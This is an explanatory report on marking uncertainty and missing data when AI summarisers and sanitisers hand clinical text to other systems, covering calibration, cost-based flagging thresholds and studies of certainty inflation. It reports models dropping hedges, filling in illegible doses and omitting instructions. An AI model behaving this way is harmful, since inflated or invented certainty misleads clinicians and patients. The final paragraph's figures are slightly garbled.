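# Flagging uncertainty in AI summaries and sanitised text passed to other systems

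## What is lost when a summary stands in for its source

People and programs increasingly act on text that an AI model has shortened, extracted or cleaned, without seeing the original. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* reports that a language model has helped write discharge letters at one London hospital trust since August 2025, and that the health service plans to use it nationally. Flagging uncertainty means marking whatever is unreliable or missing in such text, so that the recipient does not mistake a guess or a blank for a fact.

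In an invented example, a hospital doctor writes to a patient's general practice about "possible pneumonia". A smudge covers part of the drug dose, which could be 5 or 50 mg. Near the top of the letter, the doctor asks for a follow-up visit in two weeks, but the last paragraph says six weeks. The letter doesn't mention allergies. It includes the patient's name, which the practice must remove before sending any text to outside software. A model turns the letter into a short record for a scheduling program: diagnosis, pneumonia; dose, 50 mg; allergies, none; follow-up, two weeks; name, blank. Every filled field has a valid format, so the program books a visit without showing an error.

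In this report, the model that shortened the letter is the summariser, a term that also covers models that rewrite a text or copy selected fields from it. The step that removed the name is a sanitiser, as is a filter that strips hidden instructions from an untrusted web page. The scheduling program is the downstream reader, though a receptionist or a second model could fill that role. A handoff is any point where one component's output becomes another's input. A gap is anything relevant that the output cannot state reliably, whether because of the letter or the processing. A flag is any mark that alerts the downstream reader to a gap, such as a hedge, score, status code or note.

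Real records have gone wrong in much the same way. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported on a healthy Londoner in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. His file held a summary from an AI tool called Annie that listed type 2 diabetes and "likely angina", though he had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. The summary also gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City. A health service representative blamed human error, saying that a member of staff had noticed the mistakes but then saved the uncorrected version. That may well be right, but it doesn't explain the screening invitation unless someone or something further along relied on the entry. The entry carried the label "generated by Annie AI", but a label like that doesn't show which facts are in doubt.

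### Six kinds of gap

The damage in the invented record has several causes, and they call for different repairs.

| Gap | In the letter | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The source is unsure | "Possible pneumonia" | Keep the doubt, and leave room for further tests |
| The source is silent | Nothing on allergies | Ask the patient |
| The source is unreadable | A dose of 5 or 50 mg | Find a cleaner copy or ring the ward |
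| The source contradicts itself | Two weeks, then six | Ask the doctor which one stands |
| Something was removed or left unread | The patient's name | Get it from the system that holds it, if the rules allow |
| The summariser may have erred | Any field | Compare the field with the letter |

The rows in this working division overlap. If the dose is unreadable on the scan, a summariser that writes "50 mg" anyway has also made an error. Other lists divide the cases differently. *DataAbsentReason*, a code list from the health care data standards body HL7, has fifteen codes for why a value is missing, including "not asked", "asked but declined" and "masked". It splits silence and removal more finely than the table does, but has no code for a hedged diagnosis or a wrong dose, because in both cases the field has a value. A pathology prompt in *Deep reflective reasoning in interdependence constrained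 structured data extraction from clinical notes* (2026) separates "not specified" (no information at all) from "cannot be determined" (too little information to settle the matter), and uses "not applicable" for questions that do not arise. The table has no row for "not applicable" because nothing is missing in that case.

A careless record probably does most harm in the allergy field, where "none" can look like a patient's answer even if nobody asked. HL7's *Absent and Unknown Data* has separate codes for "no information about allergies" and "no known allergies". A change request to HL7 objected to a profile that used one code both for patients who had answered the question and for patients who had not been asked, and the reviewers accepted the request with modifications. Oracle's *AllergyIntolerance REST Endpoints*, the documentation for a working medical-records interface, specifies a code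 for "no known allergies" but conveys "not asked" by returning an empty response. Programs that read the response have to be written with that convention in mind. If a summariser turns the empty response into "allergies: none", the summary reports a finding that is not in the source.

The harm from an omission depends on how often the missing item matters. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, measured this harm on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six clinical risk calculators, including a pneumonia score. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, marked each finding as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then worked out the patient's risk category, querying a simulated clinician about any unknown that could change it. This put 99.4% of patients in the right category. When the same pipeline treated every unmentioned finding as normal, accuracy fell to 91.2%, and 8.5% of patients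 were placed in a category below their true risk. Vera Zúñiga built the cases so that half of the notes did not settle the category, which increases the measured harm. Real notes do not look much better, though, since only 52% of 584 published case reports contained enough information to settle it.

Telling a model to separate "no" from "not mentioned" helps only if it makes the distinction consistently. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) used three differently worded prompts to have GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano mark 17 items in hospital discharge summaries as "yes", "no" or "not documented". Median chance-corrected agreement between prompts was just under 0.7 for both models, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreement disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented". The models' answers were therefore largely consistent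 across prompts on whether a finding was present, but differed on whether the doctor had ruled it out or not mentioned it. Murin had no human reference labels, so we don't know which prompt produced the right answers.

Benchmarks for extraction software differ on whether omitting a field is the same as recording that it is empty. *ExtractBench* (2026), from February, distinguishes between a field that holds a value, one that is explicitly empty, and one that is absent from the output. Its scoring treats leaving out a real value and making one up as separate errors with different risks. A different benchmark from July, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), gives an omitted field the same score as an explicit "null". A developer who tunes a summariser on the July scoring gets no credit for making it record that a field was empty instead of dropping the field.

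The danger with the smudged dose is that the model fills it in. Models that read images of text also draw on what usually comes next in a sentence, and *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, describes this as a liability when the page is badly degraded. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test from blurred and partly covered identity cards, invoices and prescriptions, and found that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced characters that were not legible in the image. To address this, they trained a model with separate rewards for copying clear characters, keeping but marking damaged characters that a person could still recognise, and leaving a space for characters that nobody could read. The last rule would do badly on the letter, because if the smudge hides a zero, a space in its place gives "5 mg", which a program will accept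 as a dose.

Both of those models are old now. Among newer ones, *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 declined to transcribe 5 of 2,465 handwritten images, explaining each time that the writing was too hard to read. The researchers checked the five by hand and found them unusually hard even for a fluent reader. This suggests the model had good reason to decline those five, but it doesn't show how many other images the model transcribed when it should have declined.

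A summariser's errors can look like any of the other gaps. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports a case, collected by England's patient watchdog, in which an AI scribe (software that listens to a consultation and writes the note) left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should seek a repeat prescription. Anyone who reads only the note would conclude that the consultant gave no such instruction. An empty field can also come from a smudge, a privacy filter, or a second page that the model never opened. Without the source, the downstream reader can tell these causes apart only if an earlier step recorded the cause.

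### Truth, expressed certainty and confidence

The letter shows why three questions about the diagnosis field need to be kept separate: whether the patient has pneumonia, whether the record expresses as much doubt as the doctor did, and, if the model attaches a confidence score to the field, whether fields with that score are correct as often as the score implies. These questions are often confused, but *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes all three.

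Suppose a doctor's note says "possible pneumonia" and a summary shortens this to "pneumonia". If a scan later confirms pneumonia, the summary was true, but the summariser still had no grounds for stating it so firmly. This is certainty inflation, a rewrite that states a claim more confidently than its source did, and several recent tests have found that models do it often. A summary that kept "possible" would have been a good one even if the patient turned out to have bronchitis. Du, Lu and Qu (2026) point out in *Possible or Definite?* that a "possible" diagnosis may call for more imaging, while a definite one may lead straight to treatment.

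A summary can also repeat an unsupported claim with its hedge intact. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, had one model add an unsupported diagnosis to hospital notes, worded as an open possibility, and then had other models summarise the notes. The main summarising model, the open-weight Gemma-4-26B-A4B, included the planted diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. It nearly always kept "possible" or a similar word, so a check on hedges alone would have passed these summaries. The usual quality metrics showed no detectable change. The percentages are rough, because a clinician who checked 24 pairs of summaries judged only 14 of the planted diagnoses to be unsupported. The researchers tested no frontier model.

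A summariser's confidence that it has copied a diagnosis correctly is different from the doctor's confidence in that diagnosis. The summariser could reasonably score the diagnosis field at 0.99 because the words "possible pneumonia" appear clearly in the letter, even though the doctor thinks pneumonia is no more likely than not. If a system merges both kinds of confidence into one number, a downstream reader cannot know whether to recheck the letter or order an X-ray.

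### Calibration and discrimination in small numbers

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of cases it gets right. A perfectly calibrated model is right on nine in ten of the fields it scores at 0.9, and the same holds at every other score. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far a model falls short of this. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard method, which is to sort the scores into bins, usually ten of equal width, compare the average score in each bin with the share correct, and average the differences, with more weight on fuller bins.

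ECE = sum over bins of (items in bin ÷ all items) × |share correct − average score|

Suppose a model scores ten fields at 0.9 and gets seven right, then scores another ten at 0.6 and gets six right. The 0.9 bin is off by 0.2 and the 0.6 bin is exact. Each bin holds half the fields, so the expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

Discrimination is the ability of a score to rank correct items above wrong ones. Its common measure is ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers write as AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher score; the AUC is how often the bet wins. Ties count half, as in the formula in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), where C⁺ is the score of a correct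 answer and C⁻ that of a wrong one:

AUC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

If three correct fields score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.6, there are six ways to pair a correct field with a wrong one. The correct field scores higher in four pairs, lower in one and the same in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5.

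Scores can do perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose 73 of 100 fields are right and the model gives every field a score of 0.73. All the fields fall into one bin, where the average score equals the share correct, so the ECE is 0. But every right field ties with every wrong one, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as chance. (This counts a tie as half a win. The formula printed in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only outright wins and would give 0.) Now suppose the 73 correct fields score 0.95 and the 27 wrong ones score 0.85. The AUC is a perfect 1, but the ECE is about 0.27, mostly because the wrong fields score 0.85 when their accuracy is 0. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which three scores all below 0.01 have an AUC of 1 because they are in the right order.

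The 73 is close to a real figure. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) found that GPT-4o got 73.4% of invoice fields right. It was the only extraction model he tested and is now old. He trained a separate classifier to score each field, then rescaled its scores to match observed accuracy. The calibration error (ECE) dropped from 0.199 to 0.034, while the AUC, which measures how well the scores rank fields, hardly moved, from 0.928 to 0.926. This is to be expected, because rescaling changes the scores but keeps their order, apart from a few new ties. A developer whose scores rank fields badly therefore can't fix the ranking by rescaling.

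Which property a practice needs depends on how it uses the scores. If a clerk has time to check 20 of the 100 fields, the practice needs a good ranking. When every field has the same score of 0.73, the clerk has to pick at random and would find five or six of the 27 errors. With a perfect ranking, all 20 checks would find an error. If the practice instead wants the scheduling program to act unchecked whenever the chance of a mistake is below one in fifty, the scores themselves have to be accurate.

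## Deciding which gaps deserve a flag

The acceptable chance of an unchecked mistake depends on how much harm the mistake would do, how much work a check would take, and how often the check would find the mistake. If a medical practice lets its scheduling program act unchecked whenever the chance of a mistake is below one in fifty, that limit is probably far too lax for a drug dose and needlessly strict for the number of a consulting room.

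Let p be the chance that an item is wrong, L the loss if the downstream reader acts on the error, d the chance that a check catches it, and c the cost of checking. An item that goes out unmarked has an expected loss of pL. If it goes out with a flag and the reader checks it, the practice pays c every time and still suffers the loss when the item is wrong and the check misses it. The expected loss is then c + p(1 − d)L. The flag pays when this is less than pL, which simplifies to:

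p × d × L > c

Suppose a wrong follow-up date costs the practice £200 in missed appointments and repeat work, a check catches four errors in five, and each check takes £5 of a receptionist's time. The flag pays when p × 0.8 × 200 is more than 5, so when p is above 5 ÷ 160, or about 3%. Changing only L gives very different thresholds:

| Field | Loss if wrong (L) | Flag when p is above |
|---|---|---|
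| Drug dose | £2,000 | 0.3% |
| Follow-up date | £200 | 3.1% |
| Room number | £10 | 62.5% |

These losses are invented, but the differences between them are realistic. A patient sent to the wrong room can ask at the desk, but a patient given ten times the right dose may end up in hospital. If the whole record used a single 3% cut-off, a dose with a 2% chance of being wrong would not be flagged, and the receptionist would spend time checking room numbers that are almost certainly right.

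The rule assumes that the reader checks whatever is flagged and that checking never replaces a right value with a wrong one. If readers ignore some flags, the benefit of flagging and the effort of checking fall in the same proportion. The threshold for flagging still rises, but only because readers spend time reading flags they don't act on.

### Chow's reject option

The flagging rule is a variation on one from early machine reading. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the recognition of badly printed characters as a decision with penalties fixed in advance. The machine could name a character or reject it. Highleyman (1962) restated the problem with no penalty for a correct reading, a large one for a wrong reading and a smaller one for a rejection. The machine should then reject a character whenever p × L is more than the penalty for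 rejecting it, which is the flagging rule with d = 1. Here d is 1 because rejection removes the machine's guess altogether, whereas a flagged dose stays in the record, where a hurried receptionist can look at it and still miss the error.

Chow's rule requires a confidence score to be accurate only around the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty is 0.2 for a rejection and 1 for an error, so the machine should answer when it is more than 80% sure. Whether it is 88% or 96% sure makes no difference. Even this limited accuracy is hard to establish for doses. At an error rate of 0.3%, a thousand doses contain about three errors, so a developer needs many thousands of checked doses to know which side of the threshold a given score falls on.

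Later work allows the threshold to vary. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of the rule in which each item has its own rejection cost, which is equivalent to setting separate thresholds for doses and room numbers. Inaccurate probability estimates are another reason to use separate thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are inaccurate, and proposed a threshold for each class of item. A summariser's scores could easily be accurate for printed dates and much too high for handwritten doses.

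Selective prediction uses the same idea but sets a target instead of a penalty. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined coverage as the share of cases that a system answers and risk as its average loss on those cases. A developer might ask for the highest coverage that keeps the error rate below 2%. But El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that on some data, even simple linear classifiers can guarantee zero errors only by rejecting every case.

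OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two of its 2025 models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's terms, coverage fell from 99% to 48%, and the error rate among answered questions fell from 76% to 54%. The models differ in other ways too, so abstention may not explain the whole drop in the error rate. When the more cautious model answered, it was still wrong more often than right, which would be acceptable only where errors do little harm.

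### Flag, ask, withhold or pass on

A summariser can flag a doubtful item, pass it on unmarked, ask for a better source before passing anything on, or abstain by leaving the field empty and giving a reason. The table compares these options for the follow-up date. It assumes that asking the ward costs £15 and settles 95% of errors, and that an empty field costs the practice £25 because someone has to find the date from scratch.

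| Action | Expected loss | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on unmarked | 200p | £2 | £20 | £120 |
| Flag | 5 + 40p | £5.40 | £9 | £29 |
| Ask for the source | 15 + 10p | £15.10 | £16 | £21 |
| Abstain | 25 | £25 | £25 | £25 |

Passing the date on without a flag is best when the chance that it is wrong is below about 3%. Flagging it is best from there up to one in three, and phoning the ward to ask is best above that. If nobody on the ward answers, flagging remains the better choice up to 50%, and above that the summariser should leave the date out. A very doubtful value is dangerous even with a flag, because the check the flag prompts will sometimes fail and leave the value in place.

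Decision theorists judge whether to ask a question by its value of information, which is the expected result of acting after hearing the answer minus the expected result of acting now. The question is worth asking if that value outweighs the burden of asking. In the flagging rule, the check changes the reader's action with probability p × d and saves L when it does. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, estimate these quantities before deciding whether to question a user. One task mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. In one setting the method scored 14.14 on this task, against 11.49 for the best single confidence threshold. Across four kinds of task it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. Both named models are now old and none of the tasks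 involved summaries, but the mixed task resembles a record that holds both doses and room numbers, because some errors matter more than others in both.

The burden of a question also depends on when it is asked. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their task. The doctor can settle the follow-up date in seconds while the letter is still on the screen, but a week later, answering the same question means calling the ward and searching for the notes.

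### Most flags can be false and still pay

A detector can catch most errors and still have most of its flags be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 fields are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong fields and 10% of the correct ones. It raises 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its flags are right.

Whether that is good enough again depends on L. If each error costs £200, checking all 135 fields costs £675 and saves 40 × 0.8 × £200 = £6,400, so the practice should accept the false alarms. If each error costs £20, checking saves only £640 and the practice loses £35.

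The detector leaves 865 fields unmarked, and 10 of them (about 1.2%) are wrong. That rate is below the 3.1% threshold for a follow-up date, so the practice can leave unmarked dates unchecked. But it is well above the 0.3% threshold for a dose, so if the detector does no better on doses than on other fields, someone should check every dose, flagged or not.

As summarisers improve, a smaller share of flags point to real errors. If only 1% of the fields are wrong and the detector stays the same, it flags 8 real errors and 99 correct fields, so about one flag in thirteen is right. At £200 an error, the checks still pay for themselves, but a receptionist who gets a dozen false alarms for each real error may well stop checking the flags.

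### When there is time for only some of the checks

The rule so far sets no limit on how many checks the reader can make at £5 each. If the receptionist can make only 20 checks that afternoon, checking a flagged room number may leave no time to check a dose. Each check then means giving up whatever the next-best check would have saved, so the practice should rank items by p × d × L ÷ c and work down the list until time runs out. Chow also considered a budget in the 1957 paper, minimising errors for a given rejection rate as an alternative to using fixed costs.

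Ranking checks by return per minute is simple but not always optimal. Suppose the receptionist has ten minutes. One six-minute check would save £60, and two five-minute checks would save £45 each. The six-minute check has the best return per minute, but it leaves too little time for either of the others, which together would save £90. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, point out that finding the exact solution is a knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a fixed capacity). When all checks take about the same time, the ranking is enough.

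Park and colleagues tested almost the same formula, replacing d with the chance that the evidence allows a clear correction. They produced 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, made half of them wrong on purpose, and allowed 20% to be reviewed. Nearly all the answers selected for review were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by the full formula. But the evidence could correct about 43 of the errors selected by risk alone, compared with about 102 of those selected by the full formula. After review, 88% of all wrong answers remained uncorrected with the risk ranking and 72% with the full formula. The full formula kept its advantage when the researchers varied the share of wrong answers from 5% to 30%.

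However, the full formula prioritised errors that were easy to fix, such as altered numbers, and in one run left every overstated claim unreviewed. It also left more error than the risk ranking did when errors were weighted by severity. The result also depends on the researchers' scoring, which gave reviewers no credit for simply deleting a wrong answer. For a practice, removing a wrong dose is valuable even if nobody knows the right one, so d should count any check that stops the reader from acting on the error.

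A ranking needs reasonable estimates of p to work. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) looked at errors that models made with high confidence when answering financial questions. Reviewing the top-ranked 20% of answers caught between 7% and 25% of these errors when the ranking was based on the models' outputs, and between 26% and 40% when it was based on their internal states. Reviewing a random 20% would catch about 20%. The models included Llama-3.1-8B, which is small and old.

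### The six gaps in the letter

"Possible pneumonia" is the easiest case, because keeping the word "possible" has no downside and the summariser should always do it. The summariser should not also send the receptionist back to the letter, because the letter is no more certain than the record and only further tests can settle the diagnosis.

For the allergies, p is the chance that a patient has an allergy that the letter left out. Even if p is only 5%, asking the patient prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × £2,000 = £80, well above the £5 it costs to ask. This assumes that a missed allergy leads to a £2,000 loss and that asking catches it four times in five.

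If 5 mg and 50 mg are equally likely, a guessed dose is wrong half the time. Flagging the guess easily passes the test, but asking the ward is better. The flag leaves an expected loss of £205, made up of £5 for the check and £200 for the errors it misses. Asking the ward, which again costs £15 and is 95% effective, reduces the total to £65. The summariser should report both readings instead of a single figure and have someone ring the ward.

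The follow-up date is also at even odds (p = 50%), but with a loss of £200. The expected cost is £20 for asking and £25 for either flagging or abstaining. That difference is small, but the case for asking is stronger if the receptionist is already ringing the ward about the dose, because asking about the date in the same call costs almost nothing. Checks often share a cost in this way, and a program that prices each field separately will miss the saving.

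The practice knows the sanitiser removed the patient's name, so the need for a flag depends on whether the reader needs the name. A scheduling program that identifies patients by number doesn't, so one note for the whole record is enough. If the summariser never opened the second page, nobody knows what was on it. It could have listed an allergy, so the practice should be more cautious and set L as if it did.

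The remaining errors are the summariser's own, which can affect any field. For these, p has to come from an estimate of how reliable the extraction is. The threshold depends on the field, and is 0.3% for the dose and 3% for the date.

### When the summariser does not know its reader

A summariser often cannot determine L because it has no information about who or what will use the record. A pharmacist needs the dose and may never use the follow-up date, while the reverse is true for the scheduling program.

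If the summariser flagged by default, as though some reader will need every item, nearly everything would carry a flag and readers would not know where to look first. Assuming a loss of £2,000 for every field sets the threshold at 0.3% throughout, and in the batch of 1,000 fields, even those the detector passed had an average error rate of 1.2%. The summariser could instead guess what matters. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) includes a prompt for sorting the information a model needs for a question into "critical" and "supporting". That is sensible when there is a question, but a summariser writing for an unknown reader would have to guess the question too.

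The other answer is for the reader to say what matters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose something similar for tests of language models. Because a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, they suggest stating the penalty for errors with each question. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −L, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above L ÷ (1 + L). That threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The researchers tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at both penalties each would have scored higher by never answering.

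Other tests found even less response to declared stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raised the penalty from 0.1 to 100, but models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini still answered almost everything. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention but lowered it by 0.8 points. A summariser that flags a lot may likewise be responding to the wording of its instructions rather than to the reader's stakes.

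Models make some use of their own confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B tended to abstain once its confidence fell below about 39%, without being given a threshold. But a hospital can't rely on a model to use the reader's declared threshold instead of the model's own. Ordinary code can compare the model's confidence score with the reader's threshold. When Wang and colleagues applied the optimal rule to the models' stated confidence on a very hard exam, GPT-5-mini's average score under high penalties rose from −0.54 to −0.09, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. Both models would have scored zero by never answering, but they still scored below that because their stated confidence was too high.

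Moon found a similar limit. With an external threshold on rescaled scores, the models answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. They answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But with scores fitted on one set of trivia questions and applied to another, the external threshold did worse at 75% than offering the model "I abstain" as an option. A hospital that fits its scores on typed letters will probably have similar trouble with handwritten ones.

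Declarations also miss readers nobody foresaw. The false diabetes entry in the London patient's file led to an eye-screening invitation, and a declaration covering only the hospital's own needs would not have protected him. It therefore seems best to separate recording a gap from interrupting someone about it. Storing a mark beside the field adds little to c, which is mostly the reader's time, so the summariser can record every gap it knows of by default. The reader's declared losses can then determine which gaps trigger an alert. For readers who have declared nothing, the hospital can keep a short list of fields where a gap always triggers one, starting with doses and allergies.

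## Keeping the source's own doubts in the summary

Models often drop words such as "possible" or replace them with stronger ones. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from two 2026 papers, one by Belem and colleagues that mainly tests single sentences and one by Du and colleagues that tests whole clinical documents. Both papers' headline figures need careful interpretation because it is hard to measure how sure a sentence sounds.

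### Measuring how sure a sentence sounds

In an early attempt, *Aligning Uncertainty* (Kolagar and Zarcone, 2024) had GPT-4 summarise 150 education news and blog articles, then tag the expressions of uncertainty in each article and its summary so that the two could be compared. Two linguists checked the tags on 15 articles and found 58.8% of the details correct. After working through their corrections, GPT-4 got everything right on those 15 articles, but only 80.4% on two articles the linguists hadn't corrected. GPT-4 is long out of date, but later researchers also had difficulty labelling doubt reliably.

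Belem and colleagues compared whole sentences instead. Let c(x) be how certain a text x sounds, from 0 to 1. The change that a rewrite makes is then:

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A positive δ is certainty inflation, and a negative δ is deflation. Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites with a nonzero δ, so a slight change of tone counts as much as a lost hedge.

Estimating c separately for each sentence worked badly. An older classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence saying findings "suggested" something, and 0.999 to a version saying they "strongly support" it. The researchers instead had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two sentences, without telling it which was the original, and choose one of five answers from "clearly A" to "clearly B". They asked twice, swapping the order. If both answers favoured the same sentence, they kept the weaker answer. If the answers favoured different sentences, they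 counted a tie.

This judge is good at spotting deliberate changes. In a trial with an earlier prompt that offered three answers, it caught 99 of 100 sentences that the researchers had made less certain and 91 of 100 that they had made more certain. But it also found a difference in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to sound equally sure, and in 9 of those it reported that certainty had increased. The final prompt may perform differently, but a measured distortion rate of about 10% could be mostly the judge's own error.

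People find the task hard too. The researchers had 129 annotators rate 20 pairs each, drawn from a set of 240, and agreement was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator against the others, which makes the judge a reasonable stand-in for one annotator. The annotators rated only scientific findings, so the results for medical text depend on the judge without outside annotators having checked it on that kind of text.

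### Scientific findings and X-ray reports

The main experiment used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they sounded uncertain. Five models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the findings as a New York Times journalist might and put the X-ray sentences into plain language for patients. The table gives the percentage of sentences whose certainty changed.

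| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, plain language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

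Most of these changes are small. When Belem and colleagues counted only the cases the judge rated "clearly" different, the range for news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4–16%. The lower range probably better reflects how often a reader would come away with a different idea of the evidence, though it would still be far too high for a diagnosis.

Most of the models inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 were roughly balanced on the scientific findings, and Llama 3.3 deflated more than it inflated on the X-ray sentences. The results for the least certain sentences are more relevant to a hedged diagnosis. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano made between half and three quarters of the most hedged scientific findings sound more certain. For the most hedged X-ray sentences, the rate was 25% to 30%.

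Larger models did not solve the problem. When rewriting news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of findings, Gemini 3.5 Flash 69.5% and GPT-5.4 46.1%. On X-ray paraphrases, the figures were 27.4%, 18.6% and 19.0%. GPT-5.4 mostly erred in the other direction on the news task, making about 31% of findings sound less certain and 15.1% more certain. A hospital that moved to a larger model could therefore get different errors rather than fewer. The study does not cover the newer models that have since overtaken all three.

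The researchers also tested whole documents, which are closer to what a summariser handles. When the five smaller models paraphrased 500 academic abstracts or summarised each in a sentence, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match between the two versions. They raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The rate of change was only 2% to 5% for 800 full sets of X-ray findings, perhaps because most sentences in them are plain descriptions that express no uncertainty. Nobody has properly checked the judge's matching of claims against human readers, so these figures are less reliable than those for single sentences.

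Repeated rewriting made matters worse for X-ray sentences. Each model paraphrased its own output up to five times, and the judge compared every version with the original. On scientific findings nearly all the change came in the first round. On X-ray sentences Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20% after one round and 40% after five. In one case, "there could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". A check that compared each version only with the one before might have passed the first step as harmless, so the comparison should always go back to the original letter. (Hedges are not the only thing that a chain of models can lose.)

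### How often clinical hedges survive

Du and colleagues used rules to extract 9,184 pairs from 1,200 discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. Each pair consists of a medical target, such as "pneumonia", and the cue that qualifies it, such as "possible". The team then sorted the pairs into five levels.

| Level | Typical cue | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of" | 3,233 |
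| Probably present | "likely" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Undetermined | "unclear" | 467 |
| Only something to check | "rule out" | 706 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b each turned the documents into a handover summary for a clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. With basic instructions, 33% to 55% of the targets appeared in the output. Of those, the models kept 34% to 46% at the original level of certainty and removed the cue entirely from 38% to 45%. A guarded prompt, whose instructions included not turning hedged statements into definite ones, raised the best result to 62.5%. BERTScore, a standard similarity measure, stayed between 82% and 86% in all conditions, so a developer who relied on it would have missed most of these changes.

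Summaries are meant to leave some things out, but a reader who needs every doubtful diagnosis should consider omissions and lost levels of certainty together. Claude Haiku 4.5's handover summaries contained 55% of the targets and kept the level of certainty for 43% of those, so only about 24% of the original targets came through with their level of certainty intact. With the guarded prompt, about 42% did.

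The models can often recognise a hedge when asked about it. Given a short snippet and definitions of the five levels, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right level for 78.4% of 500 pairs. Du and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to prioritise hedges while writing, rather than to recognise them. That seems plausible, but the two tests aren't directly comparable, because the recognition test used short snippets and equal numbers from each level. The model also did worst on "possible", the level that matters for the pneumonia.

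The 34% to 46% figure includes plain denials such as "no pneumonia", which contain no hedge and make up 35% of the pairs. The paper does not break down the rewriting results by level, so the share of hedges that survive could be much lower or higher. The best basic result, 45.6%, shows howAwide the range is if denials were also 35% of the targets that survived. If the models kept every denial, they kept the level of only 16% of the rest. If none of the denials were scored as kept, the figure for the rest would be 70%.

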